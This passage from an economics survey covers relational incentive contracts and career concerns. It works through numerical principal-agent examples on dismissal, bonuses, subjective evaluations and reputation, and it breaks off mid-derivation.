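The required probability is about 5% in the game where 86% cooperated and 80% in the game where almost nobody did. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation only where this threshold is low. A principal faces a similar risk. If she pays 4.89 and the agent shirks, she earns 1.11 that period instead of the 6 she would have earned by paying nothing. She and the agent may both know that a better arrangement exists and still not start it. The comparison is loose, though, because a principal can explain what she expects, while players in most of these experiments could not talk to each other.

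### Punishing agents who did nothing wrong

A principal with no way to catch shirkers directly has to judge the agent by results. Suppose she dismisses him after every failure. A diligent agent then loses his job with probability 0.2 each period and an idle one with probability 0.7. Shirking adds 0.5 to the risk, just as before, but the job is worth less because even a diligent agent will keep it for only five periods on average. If f is the probability that the principal dismisses a diligent agent and q is the extra risk from shirking, the rent has to be

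c[(1 − δ)/δ + f]/q

With δ at 0.9, the rent is 2.49, compared with 0.89 when the principal never dismissed a diligent agent. As δ approaches 1, the rent falls toward 1.6 instead of zero.

As in the one-shot contract, the principal has to punish failure even though she knows the agent worked. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same problem in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price could mean weak demand or secret overproduction. The firms restrict output while the price stays above a certain level and start a price war when it falls below. In equilibrium no firm overproduces, so every price war punishes firms for weak demand.

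How much does this waste at best? In 1990 Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published a general method for computing what players can attain, which Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, places at the core of later work on long-term agreements. The method extends the idea of promised utility to games with no enforceable long contract:

1. Start with a set that contains every payoff the players could conceivably get from the future.
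2. Find the payoffs they can reach from today on if all promises about the future come from that set and nobody gains by deviating today.
3. Replace the first set with the result and repeat until it stops shrinking.

The payoffs that remain are exactly those that equilibria can deliver.

For example, suppose the wage is 8 and δ is 0.9. The principal pays only while she expects effort, and she can punish only by dismissal. An agent who worked forever without being punished would get 4 per period, or 40 in total. But he works only if a failure lowers the value of his future by at least 8.89, since 0.9 × 0.5 × 8.89 = 4. Because a diligent agent still fails one time in five, this lowers his expected payoff by 0.9 × 0.2 × 8.89 = 1.6 in present value. He can therefore get at most 4 + 0.9 × 40 − 1.6 = 38.4. The principal can then promise at most 38.4 for the future, which lowers the maximum to 4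 + 0.9 × 38.4 − 1.6 = 36.96. Repeating the calculation lowers the maximum toward 24, or 2.4 per period.

She can deliver this value by dismissing the agent after 37% of failures, chosen by a lottery that both can see, because a 37% chance of losing 24 is an expected loss of 8.89. Dismissing him after every failure is harsher than necessary at this wage. The loss of 1.6 per period, which is c × f/q, remains at any level of patience. If she can replace him easily, the next agent gets what he loses; otherwise, each dismissal destroys surplus.

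*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed when patient players can avoid such waste. The main condition is that the public results distinguish between the players, so that a deviation by one never produces the same pattern of results as a deviation by another. The players can then punish the likely deviator by shifting future gains to the others, with no overall loss. In a cartel, a low price does not reveal which firm overproduced, so all the firms suffer. In an employment relationship, only the agent's slacking makes failure more likely. If the principal can cut the agent's pay for a while and still keep him working, the principal gains what the agent loses. As with the earlier folk theorems, many inefficient outcomes are also equilibria.

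Abreu, Paul Milgrom and Pearce showed in 1991 that shorter periods can make effort harder to sustain, because each period then provides less evidence, even though the next period matters almost as much as this one. In the running example, splitting each period into ten reduces the cost of effort to 0.4 per short period. If the principal acts on each short period separately, the result depends on the kind of news she receives.

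Suppose the work is maintenance, and the news is an occasional breakdown, with probability 0.02 if the agent works and 0.07 if he does not. Punishing breakdowns costs a diligent agent an average of 0.4 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.16 per short period, or 1.6 per original period, as before. Now suppose the work is selling, and the news is an occasional sale worth 20, with probability 0.08 if he works and 0.03 if he does not. The principal can only punish him for not making a sale, which happens in 92% of short periods even when he works. That costs him an average of 0.4 × 0.92/0.05 = 7.36 per short period, while effort adds only 1 to expected output. The principal would do better to wait and judge several short periods together, as in Radner's reviews.

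People in experiments seem to understand that they should tolerate some bad results when there is noise. In one study that Dal Bó and Fréchette cover, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight. Strategies that wait for more than one bad result before punishing, or that return to cooperation after a punishment, accounted for 74% of estimated play, compared with 47% without noise.

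### When other principals hear about it

Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that all workers are identical, so a dismissed worker carries no stigma. If the next employer knows why a worker was dismissed and turns him away, dismissal costs him more, so the first employer can sustain his effort with a lower wage.

Avner Greif built a model of this kind in 1993 to explain how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, could trust agents abroad with their goods. In his account, the merchants shared news by letter, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated any of the others. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this reading of the letters and argue that the merchants also relied on courts, but the model's logic does not depend on the history.

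Suppose there are many principals like the one in the running example, with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Each period, one job in five ends for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct, and an unemployed agent with a clean record has an even chance of finding a new job for the next period. If the principals share news, they never hire an agent whom any of them has caught shirking.

| | Lowest wage that induces effort |
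|---|---|
| Principals share no news | 12.11 |
| Principals share news, agent has a clean record | 5.22 |
| Principals share news, agent has been caught before | 7.11 |

Shared news cuts the wage needed to sustain effort by more than half. Without it, that wage exceeds the 10 that effort is worth, so nobody hires for effort. The last row shows that a known shirker needs a higher wage to work honestly, so even a principal who was never cheated would join the boycott out of self-interest. The shirker has only his current job to lose, while an agent with a clean record also risks his chance of finding other jobs later.

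Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if people do not know whom they are dealing with. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, and the defection spreads until it reaches the first defector. If the group is small enough and its members are patient enough, fear of starting this spread keeps everyone cooperating.

This threat does not seem to work well in the laboratory. John Duffy and Jack Ochs matched people at random within groups of 6 or 14, under conditions in which contagion could have sustained cooperation. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, cooperation fell to about the level expected in a single meeting. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found much more cooperation in groups of four, though their payoffs would have encouraged it even in a single meeting.

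Knowing how each person has behaved helps sustain cooperation. When Camera and Casari let people see the past choices of each member of their group, 89% cooperated in the second round with a new partner who had cooperated with someone else in the first, but only 62% cooperated with a new partner who had defected. When people met the same partner again, the figures were 96% and 40%, so they reacted more strongly to how a partner had treated them than to how a partner had treated others.

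Even a very simple record can have an effect. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), each agent works with one partner as a junior and a different one as a senior. A junior who exploits a cooperating senior gets a mark that only his next partner sees. Some agents are honest and cooperate with anyone who has no mark. The rest are strategic and differ in how much they would lose if a partner exploited them. Strategic seniors always defect because they have no future partners.

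Suppose exploiting a cooperator pays three times as much as mutual cooperation, and 60% of agents are honest. Either all strategic juniors cooperate with unmarked seniors or none do, depending on what they expect of each other. If they expect more than about 24% of strategic juniors to cooperate, a clean record is worth protecting and cooperation spreads, but below that threshold it collapses. Raising the honest share to 65% lowers the threshold to about 6%.

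Erasing some of the marks before the next meeting has the opposite effect. It raises the tipping point, because a junior who exploits his partner may have no mark at the next meeting. It also makes a clean record less informative, because more of the seniors without a mark are strategic. If every mark is erased, no strategic junior cooperates.

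## What is the best contract when promises enforce themselves?

When courts cannot enforce an agreement, a principal can still threaten to dismiss the agent and, if he trusts her, promise him a bonus for good work. She keeps the promise because she wants the relationship to continue. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, worked out the best agreement two parties can sustain this way.

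### The dynamic enforcement constraint

In Levin's model, the principal offers a fixed wage and a further payment that depends on what both parties observe. A court will enforce the wage but not the further payment, which can be a bonus paid by the principal or a penalty paid by the agent. Both parties are risk-neutral and equally patient, and neither is short of money. If either fails to pay, they never trust each other's promises again.

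Let π and u be what the principal and the agent earn per period while they keep the agreement, and π₀ and u₀ what they would earn after a breach. As before, a future gain of 1 per period is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. The principal will pay her largest bonus, B, only if

δ/(1 − δ) × (π − π₀) ≥ B

and the agent will pay his largest penalty, P, only if

δ/(1 − δ) × (u − u₀) ≥ P

Adding the two conditions gives

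δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s₀) ≥ B + P

Here s = π + u is the surplus from keeping the agreement, and s₀ = π₀ + u₀ is the outside surplus, which the parties would have after a breach. Since the agent receives the fixed wage either way, B + P is the gap between his highest and lowest pay. Levin calls this condition the dynamic enforcement constraint.

In the running example, the surplus is 12 with effort. After a breach, the agent would do the job without effort and the surplus would be 6, so keeping the agreement is worth 6 per period to the pair. If both can see effort, the principal can promise 4 for effort and nothing otherwise. The gap between the two payments is 4, so the promise holds if 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 0.4.

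If they can see only whether the project succeeded, pay for success must exceed pay for failure by 8, just as in the one-shot contract. The promise now holds only if δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57, because noise doubles the payment they have to trust each other to make. Noise would not make them worse off if a court enforced the contract, since neither minds risk.

### Why the parties can divide the surplus as they like

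The constraint depends only on the size of the joint gain, not on how the principal and agent divide it. Suppose δ is 0.6, so that a gain of 6 per period is worth 9 today. If the principal keeps the whole gain, she can credibly promise a bonus of up to 9, which is more than the 8 she needs. If the agent gets the whole gain, she loses nothing by breaking a promise, so he would not believe her if she offered a bonus. But he would lose 9 by breaking his own promise, so she can pay him a generous wage and he can credibly promise to return 8 of it after a failure. If they split the gain equally, each can credibly promise to pay up to 4.5, so a bonus of 4 for success and a penalty of 4 for failure provide the required difference of 8.

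The parties can therefore agree on effort first and then use the fixed wage to divide the surplus. When the principal keeps all of it, the agent ends up with −2.4 after a failure and 5.6 after a success, as in the one-shot contract that a court would enforce. If the parties are patient enough, they can sustain this gap of 8 without a court. At a δ of 0.5, however, the future gain is worth only 6, so no combination of wages, bonuses and penalties can support the gap, whereas a court could enforce one of any size.

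### Why the contract can stay the same

Levin showed that the parties to a relational contract can do as well as possible with the same wage, the same bonus and the same effort in every period. The contract need not become more complicated as their history grows, even though the best enforceable contract for a risk-averse agent has memory.

Suppose a principal rewards a success with 5 now and a raise of 5 in the next period. With δ at 0.6, the raise is worth 3 today, so she could pay 8 now and skip the raise. The agent would have the same incentive to succeed, and the principal would be just as willing to pay, because the extra 3 she pays now saves her a raise worth 3 today. The parties can turn any later reward or punishment into a payment today in the same way.

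Once they have done so, nothing about the future depends on the past. The job is the same as it was at the start, and so is the most that the pair can earn from it. Money has already provided the incentive, so they have no reason to work less efficiently after a bad result. They can therefore repeat the contract that was best in the first period.

The argument assumes that the job does not change and that both parties see the results, have enough money, and are indifferent to risk. If any of these assumptions fails, the contract may have to change over time.

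### Two levels of pay

Many jobs produce more detailed evidence than success or failure. Levin found that under standard statistical assumptions, the best contract still pays only two amounts. The agent receives the higher amount after any result that is more likely when he works harder, and the lower amount after any other result.

In the running example, imagine that the principal can tell ordinary successes from outstanding ones:

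| Result | Probability with effort | Probability without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary success | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Outstanding success | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Effort makes an ordinary success less likely, so rewarding it weakens the agent's incentive. If the principal pays only for outstanding successes, effort raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 0.6, and a bonus of 6.67 is enough. Adding a bonus half as large for an ordinary success would raise the bonus required for an outstanding one to 7.27. The finer measure lowers the δ the parties need to 0.53, but the best contract uses it only to decide which results earn the bonus.

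In a one-shot contract, a risk-averse agent's pay usually rises in many steps as the evidence of effort gets stronger. A risk-neutral agent doesn't care how his pay varies with the results. A relational contract limits the gap between the highest and lowest pay, and the parties get the most incentive from a given gap by always paying either the highest or the lowest amount.

### When the future gain is too small

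When the agent can choose from a range of effort levels, rather than only whether to work, a shortage of trust reduces his effort gradually at first.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied a model of this kind. In one version, the agent's work is worth 1 to the firm if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. He chooses the probability of success, a, at a cost of 3a², and could earn 0.02 elsewhere. A promised bonus of b leads him to choose a = b/6, and the efficient bonus is 1. If the firm breaks its promise, he never works for it again. With an interest rate of r per period, δ/(1 − δ) equals 1/r, so the firm keeps its promise only if its profit per period is at least rb.

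At an interest rate of 5%, the firm can credibly promise the full bonus. At 7%, the largest promise the agent will believe is 0.89, which is 11% below the full bonus, and his effort falls by the same percentage. At 10%, he won't believe any promised bonus, because a smaller bonus also reduces the future profit the firm would lose by breaking its promise.

The agent may also know something that the principal does not, such as how hard the job is today. It is then efficient for him to work more on easy days, but this requires a wider pay gap. Suppose that quality q is worth q to the principal and costs the agent q²/2 on an easy day and q² on a hard one. The efficient quality is 1 on an easy day and 0.5 on a hard one. The principal must pay at least 0.25 for a quality of 0.5, to cover the agent's cost on a hard day. On an easy day he could produce the same quality at a cost of 0.125 and keep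 the other 0.125. To get a quality of 1, she must therefore pay his cost of 0.5 plus the 0.125 he could have kept.

Levin studied the case in which the agent's cost can take any value in a range. If the future gain is too small to support efficient work at every cost, the best contract sets work below the efficient level at every cost. It also requires the same amount of work on all of the lowest-cost days, and sometimes on every day. The largest bonus is needed only on the lowest-cost days, so requiring less work on them relaxes the constraint set by the future gain and leaves more of the limited incentive for higher-cost days, where it is more useful.

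Malcomson (2010), in a survey also called *Relational Incentive Contracts*, suggests that this could help explain why prices between firms often stay fixed while production costs change. He expects quality and payment to follow costs more closely where the relationship is more valuable or orders are more frequent. He adds that nobody had yet established how much of the observed rigidity comes from hidden costs.

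### Bonuses or high wages?

Because only the joint gain matters, a principal can motivate the agent with a bonus, a wage high enough that the agent won't risk losing the job, or both. In work first published in 1989, MacLeod and Malcomson showed that the same condition applies to all three. The no-shirking wage is the special case in which the agent receives the future gain and the principal has nothing to promise.

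When both parties see effort and δ is 0.4, the running example leaves no slack. Each of these contracts just works:

| Wage | Bonus for effort | Principal's gain over no effort | Agent's gain over no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the contract uses only a bonus, the principal could keep 4 by not paying it but would lose future gains worth 4. If it uses only a wage, the agent could save 4 by shirking but would lose a job worth 4. The choice between them depends largely on how easily each party could find another partner.

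Bonuses have an advantage when the parties see only results. If δ is at least 0.57, the principal can pay a bonus for success and never has to dismiss anyone. If she instead pays a fixed wage and dismisses the agent after every failure, she will sometimes dismiss a diligent agent, so δ must be at least 0.65.

### When the constant contract fails

A risk-averse agent prefers to have a large reward spread over several periods, so the best relational contract with him again has memory. In David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti's 1998 model of this case, as Malcomson describes it, the principal sees how hard the agent worked but can prove only the result. She pays him a court-enforceable sum based on the result and promises a bonus if he worked as agreed.

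After a good result, the agent receives more now and can expect more later. His later gains reduce the principal's future profit, so she has less to lose by breaking her word and can credibly promise only a smaller bonus. Periods of high total pay should therefore combine a high enforceable payment with a low discretionary bonus. Payroll records could be used to test this prediction, since one might instead expect bonuses to be largest when total pay is high.

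Limited liability also gives the principal a reason to vary the contract over time. In the running example, with δ at 0.9 and an agent who has no money, a constant contract with a bonus of 8 for each success gives the principal 96 in total and the agent 24. She cannot take his rent through a lower wage, but she can make his future rent depend on how he performs now.

Suppose the principal offers no bonus in the first period. If the project succeeds, the agent gets the constant contract from then on. If it fails, a lottery gives him a 63% chance of the constant contract and a 37% chance of a permanent return to work without effort. As in the earlier dismissal lottery, that 37% risk is just enough to make him exert effort. The principal's total rises to 100 and the agent's falls to 16.

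The pair loses 4 because the punishment wastes future work. Like the two-period contract enforced by a court, the scheme works only if the parties would not renegotiate after a failure. Yuk-fai Fong and Jin Li published a general analysis of relational contracts with limited liability in 2017.

### When only the principal sees the result

Managers often judge work in ways the agent cannot check. An analyst knows how many pages he wrote but not how useful his manager found them. If a good evaluation costs the manager 8 and a bad one nothing, she will always report that the work was bad.

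The contract has to leave the principal equally well off whatever she reports, so that she is honest, and leave the agent worse off after a bad report, so that he works. It can do both only if a bad report reduces the total that the two of them receive. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) studies this problem in a single period, in which the principal can pay out more than the agent receives. Some baseball clubs, for example, fine their players and give the money to charity, so the club gains nothing from an unfair fine. As Lang (2023) notes, economists had recognized in the 1980s that private evaluations call for payments to a third party.

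Parties in a continuing relationship can destroy value without a third party by ending the relationship. Levin studied contracts in which the principal reveals her evaluation every period and found that the best of them end the relationship after a poor enough result, even though the next period would have been as profitable as any other.

*Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) showed that the principal and agent can lose less by reviewing the work less often. In the running example, if the principal pays a fixed wage of 10, she is left with 6, the same as she would get without the agreement, so she has no reason to lie. The agent gets the whole gain of 6, though a payment at signing can divide it differently.

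If the principal reviews every period, a diligent agent loses an average of 1.6 per period to punishments, the same as when she dismissed agents after failures.

If the principal instead reviews every two periods and punishes only two failures in a row, a diligent agent is punished with probability 0.04. Slacking in the first period raises that probability to 0.14, so he must lose 4/0.1 = 40 in today's terms when punished. The average loss is again 0.04 × 40 = 1.6, but the pair now bears it once every two periods instead of every period.

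The size of the punishment limits how long a review can last. A three-period review would need a punishment of 200, but with δ at 0.9 the whole relationship is worth at most 60 more than its alternative. More patient parties have more to lose, so they can wait longer before a review. The table gives some results from Fuchs's formulas. For comparison, the surplus is 12 when both parties see the result.

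| δ | Periods between reviews | Chance of a break-up if every period failed | Average surplus per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 96% | 11.2 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 38% | 11.5 |

The principal must not tell the agent how he is doing between reviews. If the agent learned that his first project had succeeded, he would stop working, like an agent who meets Radner's quota early. Fuchs proves that the parties never need bonuses or feedback in this setting, because whatever they can achieve, they can also achieve with a constant wage, no feedback, and an agent who works until he loses his job. This result gives the high wages in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model a firmer basis, because Shapiro and Stiglitz did not show that such wages were the best contract.

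By contrast, MacLeod found that the best contract uses bonuses instead of dismissal. The results disagree less than they seem to, because the parties in his one-period model can waste money directly and so don't need to destroy value by ending the job. The agent's pay also varies little in both models. When the agent has no impression of how well he did, MacLeod's contract pays him the same for every evaluation except the worst.

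In MacLeod's model, the loss disappears as the agent's opinion of his work comes to agree with the principal's. Chan and Zheng (2009) found the reverse in a contract over several periods, where the loss grows as the two opinions come closer. If the agent is penalized only when every evaluation is bad, he has less reason to keep working hard once he can tell that his early work went well. Their best contract therefore gives more weight to later work, and of two agents with the same number of good evaluations, it favors the one who improved.

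The parties may also bring in a supervisor on a fixed salary, who has no reason to understate an agent's performance, though she might take a bribe. A firm with several agents can commit to awarding one of them a prize, so it saves nothing by judging them harshly.

### How a court can help or hurt

Most firms combine enforceable pay with promises. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, workers earned piece rates for measured output, but about half of their pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on managers' opinions of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. Paying only for measured output can do damage. In 1992, Sears stopped paying its car mechanics commissions after mechanics had misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs.

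A better enforceable contract can leave the parties worse off. Suppose that in the running example an auditor becomes available who can prove success to a court for a fee of 2 per period. Parties who no longer trust each other can now hire him and still have a surplus of 10. A breach therefore costs them only 2 per period instead of 6, and they can sustain a promise of 8 only if δ is at least 0.8. If δ is 0.7, they had a surplus of 12 before the auditor became available, but now the promise is no longer credible, so they have to hire him and settle for 10. Less patient parties, with a δ below 0.57, are better off with the auditor, since they had a surplus of only 6 before.

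Baker and colleagues explored this conflict with a performance measure that costs nothing but is sometimes misleading. On some days, the agent can raise it easily without doing much for the firm, and on others his best work hardly affects it. The agent knows which kind of day it is, so a formal bonus leads him to put in too much effort on some days and too little on others, and the firm has to compensate him for the wasted effort. Let v be the variance of the measure's response to effort, which averages one. The measure is perfect when v is zero.

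With v = 0.5, a firm that used only the formal contract would set a bonus of 1/(1 + v), or 0.67. The next table combines the formal bonus with a promised one, using the cost of effort and outside pay from earlier and an interest rate of 8%. All the figures follow from Baker and colleagues' formulas.

| Enforceable measure | Formal bonus | Promised bonus | Firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
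| None | 0 | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| Very poor (v = 4) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.059 |
| Poor (v = 2) | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.053 |
| Fairly good (v = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.036 |

The very poor measure makes the firm's promise more credible. No firm would hire the agent using that measure alone, so a firm that breaks its promise still loses him. While the firm keeps its promise, a small formal bonus raises its profit, so it has more to lose and can promise more. The promise is not credible under the fairly good measure, because a firm that has lost its workers' trust can still make money from the formal contract. A firm with this measure therefore earns about a third less profit than it would with no measure.

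Baker and colleagues found that a formal contract and a promise can be profitable together even when neither would be profitable alone. In the example with v = 4, raising the interest rate to 9% is enough to produce such a case. The promise alone is not credible and the formal contract alone loses money, but together they earn about 0.05 per period.

A formal contract can also help by covering part of the agreement. Klaus Schmidt and Monika Schnitzer studied a supplier whose quantity a court can verify but whose quality it cannot. Malcomson explains that if the contract fixes the quantity, a supplier who cheats saves only the extra cost of good quality, not the cost of the whole order, so a smaller future gain is enough to keep him honest. But the parties can also fall back on the formal contract after a breach, so here too the option of using a court can make cooperation harder.

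These results depend on an assumption about how the agent responds when the firm breaks a promise. In Baker and colleagues' model, he stops believing the firm's promises but will still accept a formal contract if it pays enough. If he would instead quit in anger, a better performance measure could not weaken the promise in this way. A broken promise might also make formal contracts harder to agree on, because many of them depend on an informal understanding that the firm will not tighten the targets later.

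### When nobody knows what the relationship is worth

The dynamic enforcement constraint limits how large a promise the agent can believe, but he can apply it only if he knows how much the principal would lose by breaking her word. A firm that plans to close a factory has little reason to protect its reputation there, and it may not tell its workers about the plan. First Boston and Goldman Sachs both cut discretionary year-end bonuses unexpectedly, and IBM gave up its unwritten policy of no layoffs in the 1990s.

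Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a principal who knows her outside option when the agent does not. Suppose that in the running example, with δ at 0.6, the principal's outside option is worth either 6 or 9 per period. A committed principal, whose option is worth 6, has a future gain of 9 in today's terms, so she can credibly promise the bonus of 8. An uncommitted principal, whose option is worth 9, has a future gain of only 4.5, so she cannot credibly promise that bonus.

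Halac shows that the committed principal cannot fully prove her commitment through the contract she offers. If an offer convinced the agent, an uncommitted principal would make the same offer, benefit from his hard work, and refuse to pay after the first success. She would gain even more from the offer than the committed principal does, because she can renege.

Bargaining power, or who sets the terms, affects only the division of the surplus in Levin's model, but here it also affects how much the parties can produce.

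When the principal sets the terms, the agent learns whether she is committed only when a bonus falls due. He needs a bigger bonus to make up for the risk that she will not pay. If he thinks she is committed with probability p, she has to promise 8/p. A committed principal can keep that promise only if it is no more than 9, so p must be at least 8/9. If the agent is that confident, he works, and he finds out whether she is committed after the first success.

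Halac finds that if the agent is less confident, the parties may be able to build trust gradually. The uncommitted principal pays some promised bonuses and withholds others, so each payment makes the agent more confident and his incentives can grow stronger. If he starts with too little confidence, the committed principal does best to act as if she were uncommitted and offer only weak incentives. In the running example, the agent then exerts no effort, because an uncommitted principal cannot credibly promise a bonus of 8.

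When the agent sets the terms, the committed principal has the opposite reason to hide the truth. If the agent knew the principal's alternative was worth only 6, he would demand everything above that. She turns down his harsher demands in the hope that he will think it is worth 9. He expects this, so he often does best by offering terms that either kind of principal would accept. If the principal cares little about the future, he can instead make a demand that only a committed one would accept.

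Halac points to accounting research that fits both motives. Firms that have made many unwritten promises to workers tend to choose accounting methods that raise reported income, while firms that face powerful unions try to make their profits look smaller. This evidence is indirect, since firms have other reasons to manage reported profits.

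## When does concern for a future career replace performance pay?

Employers rely heavily on past results to judge agents, so a manager who does well this year can expect a raise or a better offer next year, even if his current contract pays a flat wage.

In 1980, Eugene Fama argued that concern for a future career could often take the place of incentive contracts. Employers compete for managers and revise their opinion of each one as results come in, so a manager who shirks today earns lower wages later. Economists call this motive career concerns. Implicit incentives are rewards that come through renewal, promotion or a better reputation in the job market, and explicit incentives are pay that a contract ties to results.

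### How a good result raises later pay

Suppose agents in the running example differ in ability. Half are strong and succeed 100% of the time with effort and 50% without. The other half are weak and succeed 60% of the time with effort and 10% without. The average success rates are still 80% with effort and 30% without. Nobody knows which kind a given agent is, including the agent himself. The principal pays him a fixed wage, so his present job gives him no reason to work.

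After this job, he will do work that requires no effort, and competing employers will pay him what they expect him to produce, which is 10 per period for a strong agent and 2 for a weak one. Suppose they see only the result of his first job and believe he put effort into it. If he failed, he must be weak, and they pay him 2. If he succeeded, he is strong with probability 1/1.6 = 0.625, and they pay him 7.

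Effort raises his chance of success by 0.5, so it is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to him in every later period. One later period would not cover the cost of 4, but a long career would. He works if 2.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 0.62.

The agent's effort doesn't fool employers. His average later wage is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6, which is what an average agent produces without effort. But he can't safely stop making an effort, because employers would take his extra failures as evidence that he is weak.

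The size of the reward depends on what employers expect. If they expected the agent to slack, they would infer less from a failure, since even strong agents who slack fail half the time. Effort would then be worth only about 1.9 per period, and he would work only if δ were at least 0.68. When δ is between 0.62 and 0.68, he works or slacks, whichever employers expect.

### Why effort fades over a career

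Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper he first published in 1982, built a model to test Fama's claim. The agent is risk-neutral, and his result in period t is

xₜ = θ + eₜ + εₜ

where θ is his ability, eₜ his effort and εₜ luck. Ability and luck are normally distributed, with variances σ_θ² and σ_ε². Employers see every result but cannot write contracts based on it. They compete for the agent, so at the start of each period they pay him the result they expect:

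wₜ = E[θ | past results] + eₜ*

where eₜ* is the effort they expect. One more unit of effort adds one unit to the result, so effort is efficient when its marginal cost is 1.

Employers subtract the effort they expect from each result and treat the rest as a noisy measure of ability. After n results, their estimate gives each one a weight of σ_θ²/(σ_ε² + nσ_θ²). If the two variances are equal, the weight is 1/(n + 1). An extra unit of effort in the first period therefore raises the agent's wage by 1/2 in the second period, 1/3 in the third, and so on. In general, the reward for one more unit of effort in period t is

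δ/(t + 1) + δ²/(t + 2) + δ³/(t + 3) + …

The agent works until his marginal cost of effort equals this sum. The table gives its value when δ is 0.9.

| Period | Reward for one more unit of effort (efficient level = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.32 |

For the first three periods, the agent works harder than is efficient. Employers know little about him, so each result changes their opinion a lot, and he benefits from a better opinion for the rest of his career. Later, employers have a long record of his results, so one more hardly changes their opinion, and the career reward for effort eventually falls to zero.

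These figures use the correction in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu 2018), which starts the sum one period later than the original paper does. Holmström had counted a reward in the current period, although employers set the current wage before the agent works. His version would put the first figure in the table at 2.56. Heinsalu also points out that effort falls to zero only if even the first bit of effort is unpleasant, because an agent who enjoys some of his work will keep doing that much without a reward.

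Holmström cited a 1981 study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham that compared the productivity of age groups within job categories. The results suggested that younger workers were more productive, though he did not find the evidence overwhelming. Attributing the difference to effort also requires assuming that equally able people hold the same jobs at different ages.

The model also assumes that employers can predict the agent's effort exactly. If he chose at random whether to work hard, he would know better than they did how much of a result was due to his ability. Wolitzky (2024) says in the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* that this case is still not well understood.

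### When Fama is right

Career concerns can last if ability keeps changing. An executive's skills may suit one market but not the next, so employers never finish learning about him. Suppose a random shock with variance σ_s² changes his ability after each period. Employers' uncertainty about his ability then settles at a level where each new result reduces it by as much as the next shock increases it.

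From then on, they form each new estimate by putting a constant weight μ on the old estimate and 1 − μ on the latest result. With k = σ_s²/σ_ε², the ratio of the shock variance to the noise variance, the weight is

μ = 1 + k/2 − √(k²/4 + k)

An extra unit of effort raises the next wage by 1 − μ, the one after by μ(1 − μ), the one after that by μ²(1 − μ), and so on. Discounting and adding these gains gives the marginal reward:

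δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ)

If the shocks are as variable as the noise, k is 1 and μ is about 0.38. The reward is then 85% of the efficient level when δ is 0.9, and 38% when δ is 0.5.

| Shock variance ÷ noise variance | Weight on old estimate (μ) | Reward at δ = 0.9 | Reward at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

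Without discounting, the gains add up to exactly 1, so the agent eventually gets back the full value of his effort, however slowly employers learn. The only problem is the delay. Faster learning brings the gains forward, so the reward rises when ability is less stable or results are less noisy.

Fama is therefore right about a risk-neutral, very patient agent whose ability keeps changing and whose effort simply adds to the result. Heinsalu shows that "very patient" must mean a δ close to 1 but below it. At exactly 1, the agent's lifetime payoff is infinite whatever he does, so no effort level is best. Heinsalu also found an error in Holmström's general formula for changing ability. With the error, the formula would give a reward of 0.32 in the example instead of 0.85. The steady-state formula above is correct.

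Even a patient agent may work too much or too little before employers' uncertainty reaches a steady level. New agents usually work harder at first than they will once it does, because employers know least about them.

Ability can also be worth more in some jobs than in others. If employers move the people who seem most able into the jobs where ability matters most, agents gain more from seeming able than their extra work is worth, so they overwork. Holmström compares them with students who work hard for grades in courses that teach them nothing useful.

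Risk is a more basic obstacle, because an agent whose pay depends on the market's opinion of him bears all the risk from luck in his results, and he may not want to. Career concerns can also distort which risks a manager takes with the firm's money, apart from any effect on how hard he works.

### Adding a bonus

If career concerns are too strong early in a career and too weak later, a contract can compensate. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991) adds bonuses to Holmström's model and makes the agent risk-averse.

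Take two periods without discounting, and suppose pay is linear, as in the one-shot contract. The agent has constant risk aversion r, and his ability doesn't change. In the last period he has no career left to protect, so the best bonus rate follows the one-shot formula:

b₂ = 1/(1 + rc″V₂)

Here V₂ is the variance of the second result, including whatever uncertainty about his ability remains after the first.

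Competition forces employers to pay out everything they expect him to produce. He gets a share b₂ of the actual result as a bonus, so his salary must equal the remaining share, 1 − b₂, of the expected result. If employers raise their estimate of his ability by 1, his salary therefore rises by 1 − b₂. One more unit of first-period output raises their estimate by φ = σ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_ε²), so his total incentive in the first period is

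b₁ + (1 − b₂)φ

Choosing b₁ to balance effort against risk over both periods gives

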